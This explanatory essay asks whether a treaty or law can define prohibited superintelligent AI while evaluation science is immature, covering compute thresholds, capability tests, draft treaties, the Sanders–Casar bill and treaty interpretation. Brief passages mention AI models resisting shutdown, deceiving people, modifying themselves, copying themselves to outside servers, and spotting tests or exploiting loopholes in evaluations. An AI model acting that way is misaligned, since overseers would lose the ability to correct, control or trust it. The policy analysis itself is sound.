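# Can a treaty define prohibited AI before the science of AI evaluation is mature?

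## What would a treaty have to define, and what would it have to measure?

A restriction treaty for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an agreement between states to prohibit or limit the development or use of some class of AI. For the most capable systems, such treaties exist only as proposals. Many of these proposals target artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is roughly AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but they define it in different words. Under any of these definitions, someone would have to decide whether a particular system qualifies.

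Suppose a treaty is in force and an inspector must decide whether a company's newly trained large model is prohibited or allowed. The model has harmed nobody so far, but the inspector cannot wait to see whether it does, because the ban is meant to prevent that harm. The inspector also cannot tell by examining the model itself, which consists of perhaps hundreds of billions of numbers that no human wrote and nobody knows how to interpret with any confidence.

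A rule can produce false positives, which are models it prohibits although they lack the danger it targets, and false negatives, which are models it allows although they have that danger. A definition has to be acceptable both to people who fear human extinction and to people who think that fear is overblown. The first group will tolerate a great many false positives to avoid one false negative, while the second expects a treaty to produce little except false positives.

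The question became practical within about a year. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). On 3 September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced development until a new regulator has rules in place. The bill would also direct the US government to seek agreements against superintelligence abroad (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the AI company OpenAI,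 proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The same day the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked states to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He did not ask for a ban, but the announcement from his office promises that the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

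### What the inspector is looking at

Developers build a large model in several stages, and a treaty could apply to any of them. In the first major stage, pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model (its weights) whenever it makes a mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

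The size of such a run is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic steps that the chips perform. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ steps a second, about the peak speed of the widely used H100, would take about 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while a thousand of them would take about twelve days.

Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way. In post-training, developers show the model examples of the behaviour they want, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, testing it between rounds until it meets their specification. One cheap variant is distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

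Developers can also make a model more capable after training, while it is being used, a stage engineers call inference or run time. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they get more computing power for those steps. Developers also add scaffolding, software that supplies memory, a web browser or other tools, so that the model can pursue a goal over many steps.

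The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since January 2025, improvements in AI have come increasingly from post-training and run-time computing rather than from larger models. This makes a prohibition harder to draft, because a model that passes inspection in March can gain abilities by June without any new pre-training if someone trains it a little more, lets it work for longer or connects it to better tools. The drafter has to decide whether the prohibition covers the training run, the weights or the whole working system, and each choice leaves a different gap.

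### From the danger to the verdict

Several steps lie between the fear that motivates a treaty and what an inspector records. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a global halt, is specific enough to show all of them.

| Step | Meaning | In the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The outcome that states want to prevent | AI permanently disempowers humanity, and people plausibly die out |
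| Legal term | The words that name the prohibited thing | Artificial superintelligence: AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks |
| Proxy | A measurable quantity that stands in for the danger | Total FLOP in training |
| Threshold | The value at which a legal consequence begins | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, a ban; from 10²² to 10²⁴, approval and monitoring; below that, nothing |
| Measuring procedure | The way anyone obtains the value | Locating AI chips, tracking new ones, inspecting what they do |
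| Finding | The verdict on one case | This run was, or was not, over the line |

The chain can break at every step, starting with the legal term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls AI ability "jagged". In the evidence up to December 2025, leading systems answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A later system with a few such gaps would not be smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks, but it might still be able to do AI research by itself or attack a power grid. Scher and colleagues see this difficulty. They say they aim to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, which is some way short of the superintelligence in their title.

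The proxy can then stop tracking what it stands for. Algorithms and data improve, so the same FLOP produces a more capable model each year, and distillation lets a small training run reproduce abilities that first required a large one. A cap on FLOP alone would let these more capable models through, which is why the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field's terms, calls the general problem "governance misspecification", in which a term that lawmakers choose as a proxy for their purpose either never fits it or stops fitting as the technology changes. It gives the example of US export controls in the 1990s, which set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to update the number six times within a decade, and the controls still became less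 and less effective at keeping computing power from US adversaries.

Any choice of threshold is, for now, guesswork. Scher and colleagues write that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels", so they set it low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A new run of either size would be illegal under the draft, although models of that size were already publicly available when it was written. A critic will call banning such runs a false positive, while the drafters see it as a safety margin. They disagree about how much caution is worth, and measurement can't settle that.

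The measuring procedure cannot cover every chip. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At peak speed, 16 H100s pass 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Both times double if the chips run at half their peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates. A run of a few weeks on that equipment would therefore need official approval, but no inspector would be there to notice if nobody had requested it.

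Inspectors can count training compute correctly and still disagree about whether a model is banned. Suppose complete chip records show that a developer used 10²³ FLOP to train a small model on the outputs of a large one. An inspector who counts only the small model's training run finds it under the ban's threshold. Another adds the 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the large model and finds it over. To prevent such disputes, the treaty would have to specify which training runs count toward a model's total.

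### Testing what a model can do

FLOP can at least be counted, but it is only an indirect measure of danger. The obvious remedy is to test the model itself, and evaluators have many methods for doing so. The most common is automated evaluation, in which software (often another AI model) grades the model's responses to a fixed set of questions or tasks. Other methods give the model tools and a long task, or measure how much better people do a piece of work with the model's help than without it.

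A test shows what a model did, but what matters for a treaty is what the model *can* do. Evaluators therefore use elicitation, which means trying to get a model to show the most it is capable of. A model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens gets no marks for it, whether or not it knows the answer, so evaluators rewrite their prompts over successive rounds to reduce refusals and misunderstandings. If they stop too soon, they underestimate the model, which can lead to a false negative under a treaty. They can also tune the set-up so closely to one test that the score overstates the model's ability.

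Elicitation can conflict with equal treatment, which a treaty also needs. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to always grade outputs in the same way. But it says they may have to prompt each model differently to find the most it can do. This is sensible science, but a government that loses a ruling could easily complain that the inspectors tried harder with its model than with its rival's.

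### What a mature measurement would offer

Drunk-driving law has the kind of measurement a treaty drafter would want. Everyone agrees that the quantity to measure is the concentration of alcohol in the body. Technicians calibrate each device against a sample of known concentration. The device has a known margin of error, and a second laboratory with a second device gets nearly the same answer. The legal limit is still only a proxy for dangerous driving, since some people drive badly below it and others drive passably above it. Courts accept it because the measurement is reliable and because decades of crash records connect alcohol concentration with accidents.

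Training compute, counted in FLOP, can be measured fairly reliably, but there is nothing like crash records to link it to harm. Capability tests try to measure something closer to the danger, but their scores may be unreliable.

Keller, Steed and Bergman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measure, let alone show that the measurement is valid. In their example, a test can record "accuracy at answering math problems", but people then claim that the model is capable of "mathematical reasoning". A treaty would require a much larger inference, from a score on some set of tasks to "able to escape human control". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the wish to grade by machine draws evaluators toward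 whatever a machine can easily score, which may make that inference larger still.

AI evaluations are also weak on error and calibration. Keller and colleagues find that some presentations of results leave out even basic error bars, and they list how to reconcile conflicting benchmarks as an open question. The network's guidance has no equivalent of the alcohol sample of known strength. The nearest thing is a human baseline, the score that people get on the same test, but Keller and colleagues report that many evaluations lack a relevant one. A model's score can also rise without any gain in ability if the test questions leak into its training data. Once every leading model scores near the top, the test no longer separates them.

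Test results before a model's release do not reliably predict its usefulness or risk afterwards, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Test scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real tasks are messier than test questions, so a rule based on such scores would catch some models that are less capable than they look. Tests could also miss a dangerous ability, because it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. The shortcomings raised at a July 2026 meeting of nearly 200 researchers and officials included evaluations that run on a fraction of the computing power a model gets in real deployment, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, by the research organisation FAR.AI.

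In July 2026, ten governments' institutes agreed on a common set of practices for evaluators anywhere, but the document covers only automated evaluations. It refers readers elsewhere for the particular difficulties of testing agents (systems that act over many steps with tools), and it leaves out studies of how much a model helps its user, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and the interpretation of results. An inspector would need most of these. China is not a member of the network, and Scher and colleagues think no halt could work without it.

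Some proposals would eventually require measuring safety as well as ability. The 2025 call would lift the prohibition once scientists broadly agree that development is safe and controllable. Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, The Straits Times reports in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A treaty on those terms could therefore enter into force before anyone knows how to test whether the condition for ending the ban has been met.

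Waiting for better instruments is risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed in the meantime. The instruments also may not catch up. AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors, and the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 cautions that if this speeds up progress, capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to measure them.

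## How do current proposals word the prohibition?

A drafter who wants to ban dangerous AI can name an outcome (such as human extinction), a capability (something a system can do), an input (such as the FLOP used in a training run), or an activity (such as research into better training methods). The choice determines what an inspector has to check. Chip records may be enough to establish an input, but establishing a capability requires a test. An outcome needs no test, but once it has occurred, inspection may be too late to help.

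Real drafts mix these kinds, and drafts that sound alike can give opposite verdicts on the same model.

### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses two different definitions of superintelligence. The one in the paper by Scher and colleagues requires AI to outdo humans at *all* cognitive tasks. Article II of the institute's draft treaty, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as any AI that surpasses people at mental work by so much that it "could plan and successfully execute" humanity's destruction.

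A system that was very bad at crosswords but excellent at virology, hacking and persuasion would not meet the first definition but might well meet the second. Whether a system meets the second definition also depends on the world around it, because the success of a plan to destroy humanity depends partly on vaccines, network security and how alert people are. An inspector who applied the definition literally would have to assess the world's defences as well as the model.

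Under Article I of the draft treaty, states promise not to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI) and not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". The stated reason for the second promise is that nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence. The prohibition depends mostly on this second promise, which restricts activities. Later articles specify which activities count, and under Article II, anyone who breaks the draft's limits on AI development without authorization is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

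Some of the secondary definitions matter more than the main one. Article II defines a "training run" as any computation that optimizes an AI's parameters (its weights), including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so training a finished model a little more counts as a training run. But the article's definition of the "methods used to create frontier models" excludes anything that does not change the weights of a trained model, such as prompting. This exemption is sizeable because much recent progress has come from what developers do with a model after training it.

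### The American bill

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a national bill, but its wording could shape a treaty. The new AI department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), and American negotiators would presumably start from the bill's wording. Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

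The wording of the American proposal changed within three weeks. On 3 September 2026 its sponsors published a one-page summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which defined superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition also covered any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

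A statement from Sanders' office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, gives yet another list of systems to outlaw. It includes systems that "surpass human intelligence" and systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". Under the summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of that last ability, so a model that resists shutdown would be repaired rather than banned.

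Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, and its full text is now public as Senate bill S. 5493. The main definition looks narrower than the summary's. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, says it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in *most* domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), likewise has "exceeds" where the summary had "match or exceed". The bill's temporary pause is based on training compute instead of capability, and applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations.

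The bill's second ban is much wider. Del Schlangen writes in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that it covers six of what the bill calls precursor characteristics, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, including within a company. The first on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the capacity to hack into computers by getting around restrictions. Roll Call mentions the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

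### Proposals that leave the line open

In *Chapter 8* of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who campaigns against building AI that would replace people, separates what governments must prohibit from what they must manage. The prohibited part is primarily "runaway to superintelligence", which is a process more than a machine. He wants definitions of it to be "as crisp as possible", and verification and enforcement to be practical. Existing general, powerful systems fall on the managed side, where he expects many grey areas and wants strong institutions to handle them.

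He turns to hardware for a more precise limit. He argues that computing power is easy to count and audit once good rules exist, and that, unlike software, it cannot be moved across borders for free. Chips could be licensed for a fixed amount of training or use and stop working when the licence ran out, or be blocked from connecting to chips outside an approved list. A regulator could then cap computing inputs directly, without measuring how capable any system is. This does not establish that the cap would stop a runaway AI.

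In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026), who leads the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to act now and not wait for "another warning shot". Any wording that meets this demand has to be usable before the next serious accident.

OpenAI's call for limits on how far AI may surpass people does not yet include a number. Setting one would be hard because there is no unit for measuring that gap. Compute can be counted in FLOP, but "twice as smart as a person" has no definite meaning, and a model may get twice as many test questions right only because the test was easy.

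### The verdicts on a current model

Applied to a leading model of late 2026, these texts disagree about almost everything.

| Text | What it names | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, paper | AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | Capability | Legal, because "all" is a very high bar |
| *Article II* | AI that could destroy humanity | Capability to cause an outcome | Legal, as far as anyone can tell |
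| *Article I* | Activities that materially advance toward superintelligence | Activity | Depends on what people use the model for |
| Sanders and Casar, summary | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range | Capability | Very probably illegal |
| S. 5493, main ban | AI that beats people in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Capability | Depends on who lists the tasks |
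| S. 5493, precursor ban | AI with any of six traits | Capability | Illegal, on the sponsors' own description |
| S. 5493, pause | Systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations | Input | Further development stops if training reached that size |
| Aguirre | Runaway to superintelligence | Activity | Legal, under supervision |
| OpenAI | AI too far beyond human ability | Capability | None without a number |

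The phrase "match or exceed" makes the September summary's definition of superintelligence too broad, because it includes AI that only matches people. Most researchers call that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Scher and colleagues expect to come before superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day as the summary, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Astra does qualify, it already met the sponsors' definition of superintelligence when it was released.

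It probably met the definition even if Brockman was wrong. The summary does not specify which humans to use for comparison. Compared with a typical adult, a leading model does well at translation, programming, exam questions in dozens of subjects and summarizing long documents, and a prosecutor could fairly call that a broad range. Evidence of what the model does badly would not help the defence much, because "a broad range" leaves room for failures elsewhere. If the model fell short as sold, the wording about easy modification would let the prosecutor ask what it could do after a week of extra training.

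Replacing "a broad range" with "most" removes only some of the ambiguity, because the result can depend on whether tasks or domains are counted. Suppose examiners agree on 160 tasks, 20 in each of eight domains. A model beats people on every task in four domains and on eight of the 20 tasks in each of the others. It has then won most of the tasks (112 of 160, or 70 per cent) but only half of the domains. Under a test of "most domains or tasks", a prosecutor could rely on whichever count favours the case. Both sides will also fight over who draws up the list.

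The second part of the summary is also imprecise. It lists both overthrowing and undermining the US government as examples of disempowering humanity. Overthrowing the government would be an extraordinary feat for a machine, but undermining it might take no more than a good disinformation campaign or a few stolen databases.

A ban this broad loses support. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the US Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary. Yet in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the proposal the day it was announced, because he rejects a permanent ban that the US imposes alone. A permanent ban is much harder to accept if it starts at human-level AI than if it covers only AI with the power to end humanity.

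### Does the precursor list outlaw today's AI?

Schlangen's case against the introduced bill rests mainly on a press release in which its sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both traits, and either one is enough for a model to be prohibited. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw models that frontier laboratories have already built.

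A press release does not bind a court, and "automate" is more ambiguous than Schlangen allows. Automating "the process" could mean automating parts of it or all of it, and a September report on OpenAI's use of agents in its own research gives evidence for both readings (Fortune, 2026). Experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, and several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now did much of that work. But people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a human to step in at least once. The model is therefore illegal if partial automation counts, but legal for now if the prohibition covers only automation of the whole process.

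The alternative trait, "greatly accelerate", is also problematic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen grants that people could argue about whether a doubling is "great", and they would, because prison is at stake.

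Other traits on the list are even broader if a court reads them literally. A model that can write a detective story with a convincing false trail has some capacity to deceive humans, and an agent that edits its own stored instructions is arguably modifying its own functions. A sensible judge would look for narrower meanings, but a cautious company lawyer might not count on that, especially since the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. After that press release, it would be hard for a laboratory to claim it was unaware of the risk.

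Whether this is a mistake depends on what the bill's sponsors want. Sanders thinks it is irresponsible to let companies push ahead when their own leaders say they are losing control. Someone who agrees may be content for the prohibition to cover current models. Casar, though, told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Reason reports that in November he suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI in a repeating cycle. The existing bill uses that term once and never defines it.

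The draft treaty avoids part of this problem by prohibiting conduct. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI progress while letting people keep using existing AI. Under *Article I*, a hospital could run a current model to summarize patients' notes, but a laboratory that used the same model to invent better training algorithms would be materially advancing toward superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the model is being used for, which they cannot learn by testing it.

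Another phrase in the article, "seek to develop", can be applied without measuring AI. Many laboratories openly say that they want to build AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task. A state that let them continue would be in breach from the treaty's first day, and the laboratories' websites would provide the evidence, although the laboratories could quickly rewrite them.

### Can a ban bite before the harm?

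Schlangen objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who moved into AI safety, thinks a ban on AGI is useless unless it bans systems for what they could do. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), she criticizes proposals that define AGI as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction.

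She argues that regulation has to work before a catastrophe happens. If the law defines prohibited AI only by its final outcome, nobody can apply the law until that outcome has occurred, and "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it". She concludes that the law must name the features that make the outcome possible, such as autonomous replication (a system copying itself without help), scalable resource acquisition and systematic deception.

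Hernandez wants strict liability for AI, so that a developer is responsible if its system has the forbidden feature, whatever the developer's motives. She points out that ordinary law already works this way. European data-protection authorities can fine a company for inadequate security even if nobody has broken in. A European manufacturer is liable for a defective product however careful it was, and an American firm that supplies restricted software without a licence commits an offence whatever it intended.

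The argument is weak where it treats the capability to cause extinction ("could lead to extinction") as extinction itself. The law forbids people to keep bombs at home, and the police can act before one explodes because an expert can take the device apart and determine what it would do. *Article II* and the American bill both refer to what an AI is able to do, so neither logically requires a catastrophe before it applies, and no text in the table bans an outcome alone.

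Hernandez identifies a problem of proof. Inspectors can't examine an AI system the way they would take a device apart, because nobody can read a plan for human extinction off the weights. If no earlier test exists, the only conclusive evidence that a system could destroy humanity is that it does, and her objection holds in full. Partial tests would weaken the objection in proportion to how much they reveal. For example, if a model copied itself to outside servers, broke into hardened networks and lied to its operators, an inspector would have grounds to infer the danger before a catastrophe. These tests cover much the same precursors that she wants the law to name, so her recommendation still stands even though she overstates the argument for it.

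The American bill shows that naming precursors also has a drawback. A trait that appears earlier on the path to catastrophe gives regulators more time to act, but it is also found in more systems that are harmless. Hernandez wants a ban precise enough to stop the dangerous systems while "still permitting beneficial progress", because she doubts that states will agree to halt all frontier development. Early precursors can still be imprecise. "Systematic" deception and "scalable" resource acquisition need as much defining as "greatly" accelerating research, and she says that her examples are not formal proposals.

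### Does the wording have to be crisp?

Perhaps the drafters are demanding more precision than they need. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose question Hernandez sets out to answer, asked whether fuzzy definitions of AGI are really a problem "when the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time". Murder, for example, depends on what the killer intended and believed, and courts convict people of it even though no instrument can measure either. A fuzzy ban could also deter people who could never be convicted under it, since most researchers want to publish their work and would rather not have a career that their society regards as criminal.

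Hernandez replies that society can absorb errors in ordinary cases. If a jury mistakes manslaughter for murder, the result is tragic for a few people, but society might not survive one wrong acquittal under an AGI ban. She also expects such a ban to follow the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits certain uses of AI, enforces this mainly through fines, and by her account lets companies build the same systems internally. She expects firms to treat the fines as a business expense. She compares such firms to multinationals that avoid perhaps 80 per cent of the tax the laws were meant to collect and have audited books showing they did nothing illegal.

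The first reply is strong, though it supports caution more than precision. A society that cannot tolerate one wrong acquittal could also draft broadly and accept many wrong convictions, which is roughly what the precursor list does. The tax example weakens her argument. Precise tax rules let accountants go right up to the legal limit, so many countries have added deliberately vague anti-avoidance rules. Hernandez fears that companies will game a crude limit on computing power, but they could game a precise capability threshold too.

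Her prediction about fines has not held for the American bill, at least on paper. The bill provides for up to 20 years in prison, and the September summary added a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A firm facing a fine may test the limits of a vague phrase like "most domains or tasks", but an executive facing prison will probably stay well clear of them and may abandon some harmless projects as a result.

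The analogy with murder has a gap that neither of them discusses. In a murder trial, everyone agrees that someone has died and that this is terrible, and the fuzzy part is the defendant's state of mind. Attempt and conspiracy are closer analogies because courts punish them without waiting for the harm, but jurors still know what the completed crime would have looked like. In a trial over a prohibited AI, there may be no victim and no earlier case, and the expert witnesses may disagree about whether the AI is dangerous at all.

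## How precise does international law require a definition to be?

A treaty restricting AI would bind states first, and criminal trials over prohibited AI would come late in its life. States may make promises to each other in much looser language than a legislature may use to define a crime. Arguments about whether "superintelligence" is too vague to ban often conflate three requirements. A treaty is valid if it binds the states that joined it, and a badly worded ban can easily meet that requirement without being much use. It is usable if people who disagree about a case can work out from the text who is right. It is enforceable if one state can show that another has broken it and can do something in response.

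### Can a treaty be too vague to bind?

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 treaty about treaties, contains the rules on validity. Articles 46 to 53 list the grounds for invalidating a state's consent or the treaty itself. A state can argue that its representative plainly lacked the constitutional power to commit it, or ignored limits that the other side knew about. It can also plead error, fraud or the bribery of its representative. A treaty is void if someone coerced the representative, if another state obtained it by unlawful force, or if it conflicts with a norm that no state may contract out of, such as the prohibition of genocide.

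The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lists the grounds for invalidating a treaty, and vagueness is not one of them. The list is complete, because Article 42 allows challenges to a treaty's validity only under the Convention's own rules. States could therefore validly ban "highly intelligent machines" without defining the term.

Immature science seems most likely to trigger the ground of error (Article 48). A state might join a ban because it believes that 10²⁴ FLOP separates safe training runs from dangerous ones, and researchers might later show that it doesn't. The article covers mistakes about a fact that formed an essential basis of the state's consent, but not if the state had reason to suspect the mistake. Scher and colleagues, who proposed that threshold, admit that nobody knows where the danger begins. If the treaty's preamble repeated that admission, a state would find it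 very hard to win a plea of error.

Very vague wording can also cast doubt on a treaty clause's legal force. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a study of what makes some international agreements more law-like than others, notes that some clauses have this problem because they are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance. One example of general wording is a North American labour agreement that requires its parties to "provide for high labor standards". The US State Department's manual treats vague undertakings with no criteria for performance as a frequent sign that the states did not mean to be legally bound. The British prime minister's principle that humans must always keep control of AI would raise the same doubt if a treaty added nothing more specific.

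### How would a tribunal read the words?

Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 obliges its parties to perform it in good faith. A state can therefore argue that another has breached the treaty by following its wording while defeating its purpose, for example by splitting one prohibited training run into ten permitted ones.

Under Article 31(1), interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and annexes (text in Villiger 2009, *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*). A preamble about human extinction or a technical annex with numbers would therefore help a tribunal interpret an unclear prohibition.

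"Superintelligence" may not have an ordinary meaning yet. Roll Call reports that in September 2026 President Trump said he would use the word for AI in general, because "artificial" makes AI sound fake. In that sense, a ban on superintelligence would cover spam filters. Article 31(4) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended one. Whoever relies on that meaning has to establish it, so drafters would be wise to write it down.

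Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention also requires interpreters to take account of later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, and of later practice that shows such an agreement. States could therefore sign a ban with a rough definition and agree on a more precise interpretation in, say, 2029, when the tests have improved. Later practice could also weaken the ban. If laboratories in several countries trained borderline models and no party objected, a developer's government would have some basis to argue that all the parties had accepted them as legal.

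Article 32 allows interpreters to consult the negotiating record and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty. They may use this material to confirm a reading, or to find one if the ordinary method leaves the text obscure or gives an absurd result.

Dörr and Schmalenbach (2012), in *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, begin their discussion of Article 31 by observing that no legal text can be so perfect that its meaning is never in question. Requiring an AI definition that nobody could dispute would therefore set a standard that no treaty meets.

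### The river case

The International Court of Justice (2009) used these methods to settle a dispute over a phrase in an 1858 treaty. The treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan River and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua translated this as "with articles of trade", which would let Costa Rica carry goods but not passengers. Costa Rica translated it as "for the purposes of commerce" and wanted to carry tourists too.

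Nicaragua was not a party to the Vienna Convention, and the river treaty predated it by more than a century. The court still applied the principles of Articles 31 and 32 because they also reflect customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. That is useful for an AI treaty because the United States has never ratified the Convention.

The court preferred Costa Rica's translation, mainly because Nicaragua's made the rest of the sentence meaningless. It also considered an 1857 treaty that the two countries signed but never brought into force. That treaty used the phrase "artículos de comercio", which clearly means goods, and the court inferred that the negotiators changed the wording because they wanted a different meaning. A tribunal could reason the same way about AI. If treaty negotiators replaced "match or exceed" human performance with "exceed", as the sponsors of the American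 bill did in September, a state could argue that AI that only matches human performance is legal.

The International Court of Justice rejected Costa Rica's broader claim that "commerce" covered nearly any contact between people, including visits by officials to riverside villages. The court reasoned that Costa Rica's right of navigation would then have covered almost all navigation, and the words "for the purposes of commerce" would have had no effect. By the same reasoning, a tribunal should hesitate to read "materially advance toward ASI" so broadly that it includes every university course on machine learning.

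Nicaragua argued that the court should read Costa Rica's right narrowly because it limited Nicaraguan sovereignty. The court rejected this argument too and held that clauses limiting sovereignty should be interpreted like any others. A government whose laboratory was accused of violating an AI ban therefore could not count on a narrow reading of the ban.

### Words that change their meaning

Nicaragua also argued that in 1858 "commerce" meant trade in goods, and that the court should keep to that meaning. The court answered that states sometimes intend a word's meaning to change over time. It presumes this, as a general rule, if the term is generic, the parties must have known that its meaning was likely to evolve, and the treaty is meant to last for a very long time. "Commerce" met these conditions because it was a generic term in a perpetual treaty, so Costa Rica could carry tourists, provided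 that someone paid more than a token price for the trip.

The presumption does not apply to every old word. The judgment cites earlier cases in which the court kept to a term's original meaning, including one about the "centre of the main channel" of a river in an 1890 agreement.

A permanent AI treaty would contain both sorts of term. "Frontier model" is generic, and its meaning would probably change as the frontier moved, while a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stay the same until somebody changed it. "Smarter than humans" is harder to interpret because humans can change too. If people in 2040 do most of their thinking with AI assistants, "humans" could mean people with those assistants or people without them. The first reading would allow much more powerful AI. Since the presumption concerns what the parties intended, a sentence in the treaty could settle the question in advance.

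Leaving the definition to judges would be slow. Costa Rica brought its case against Nicaragua in September 2005, over restrictions that began in the 1980s and 1990s, and received judgment in July 2009. Nicaragua did not contest the court's jurisdiction, but a state accused of secretly building superintelligence might well contest it.

### What can other states do about a breach?

Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets states respond to a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty without justification or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. If one party to a multilateral treaty commits such a breach, the other parties can unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty. Any of them can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret superintelligence project surely would. It has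 to notify the other parties first and, unless the matter is especially urgent, wait at least three months for objections.

This remedy is a poor fit for an AI ban, because a state that suspends the ban in response to a rival's project is then free to start its own. A mistaken accusation could produce the race the treaty was meant to prevent. States can respond in other ways, such as trade measures, but these are also easier to justify with evidence that third countries accept.

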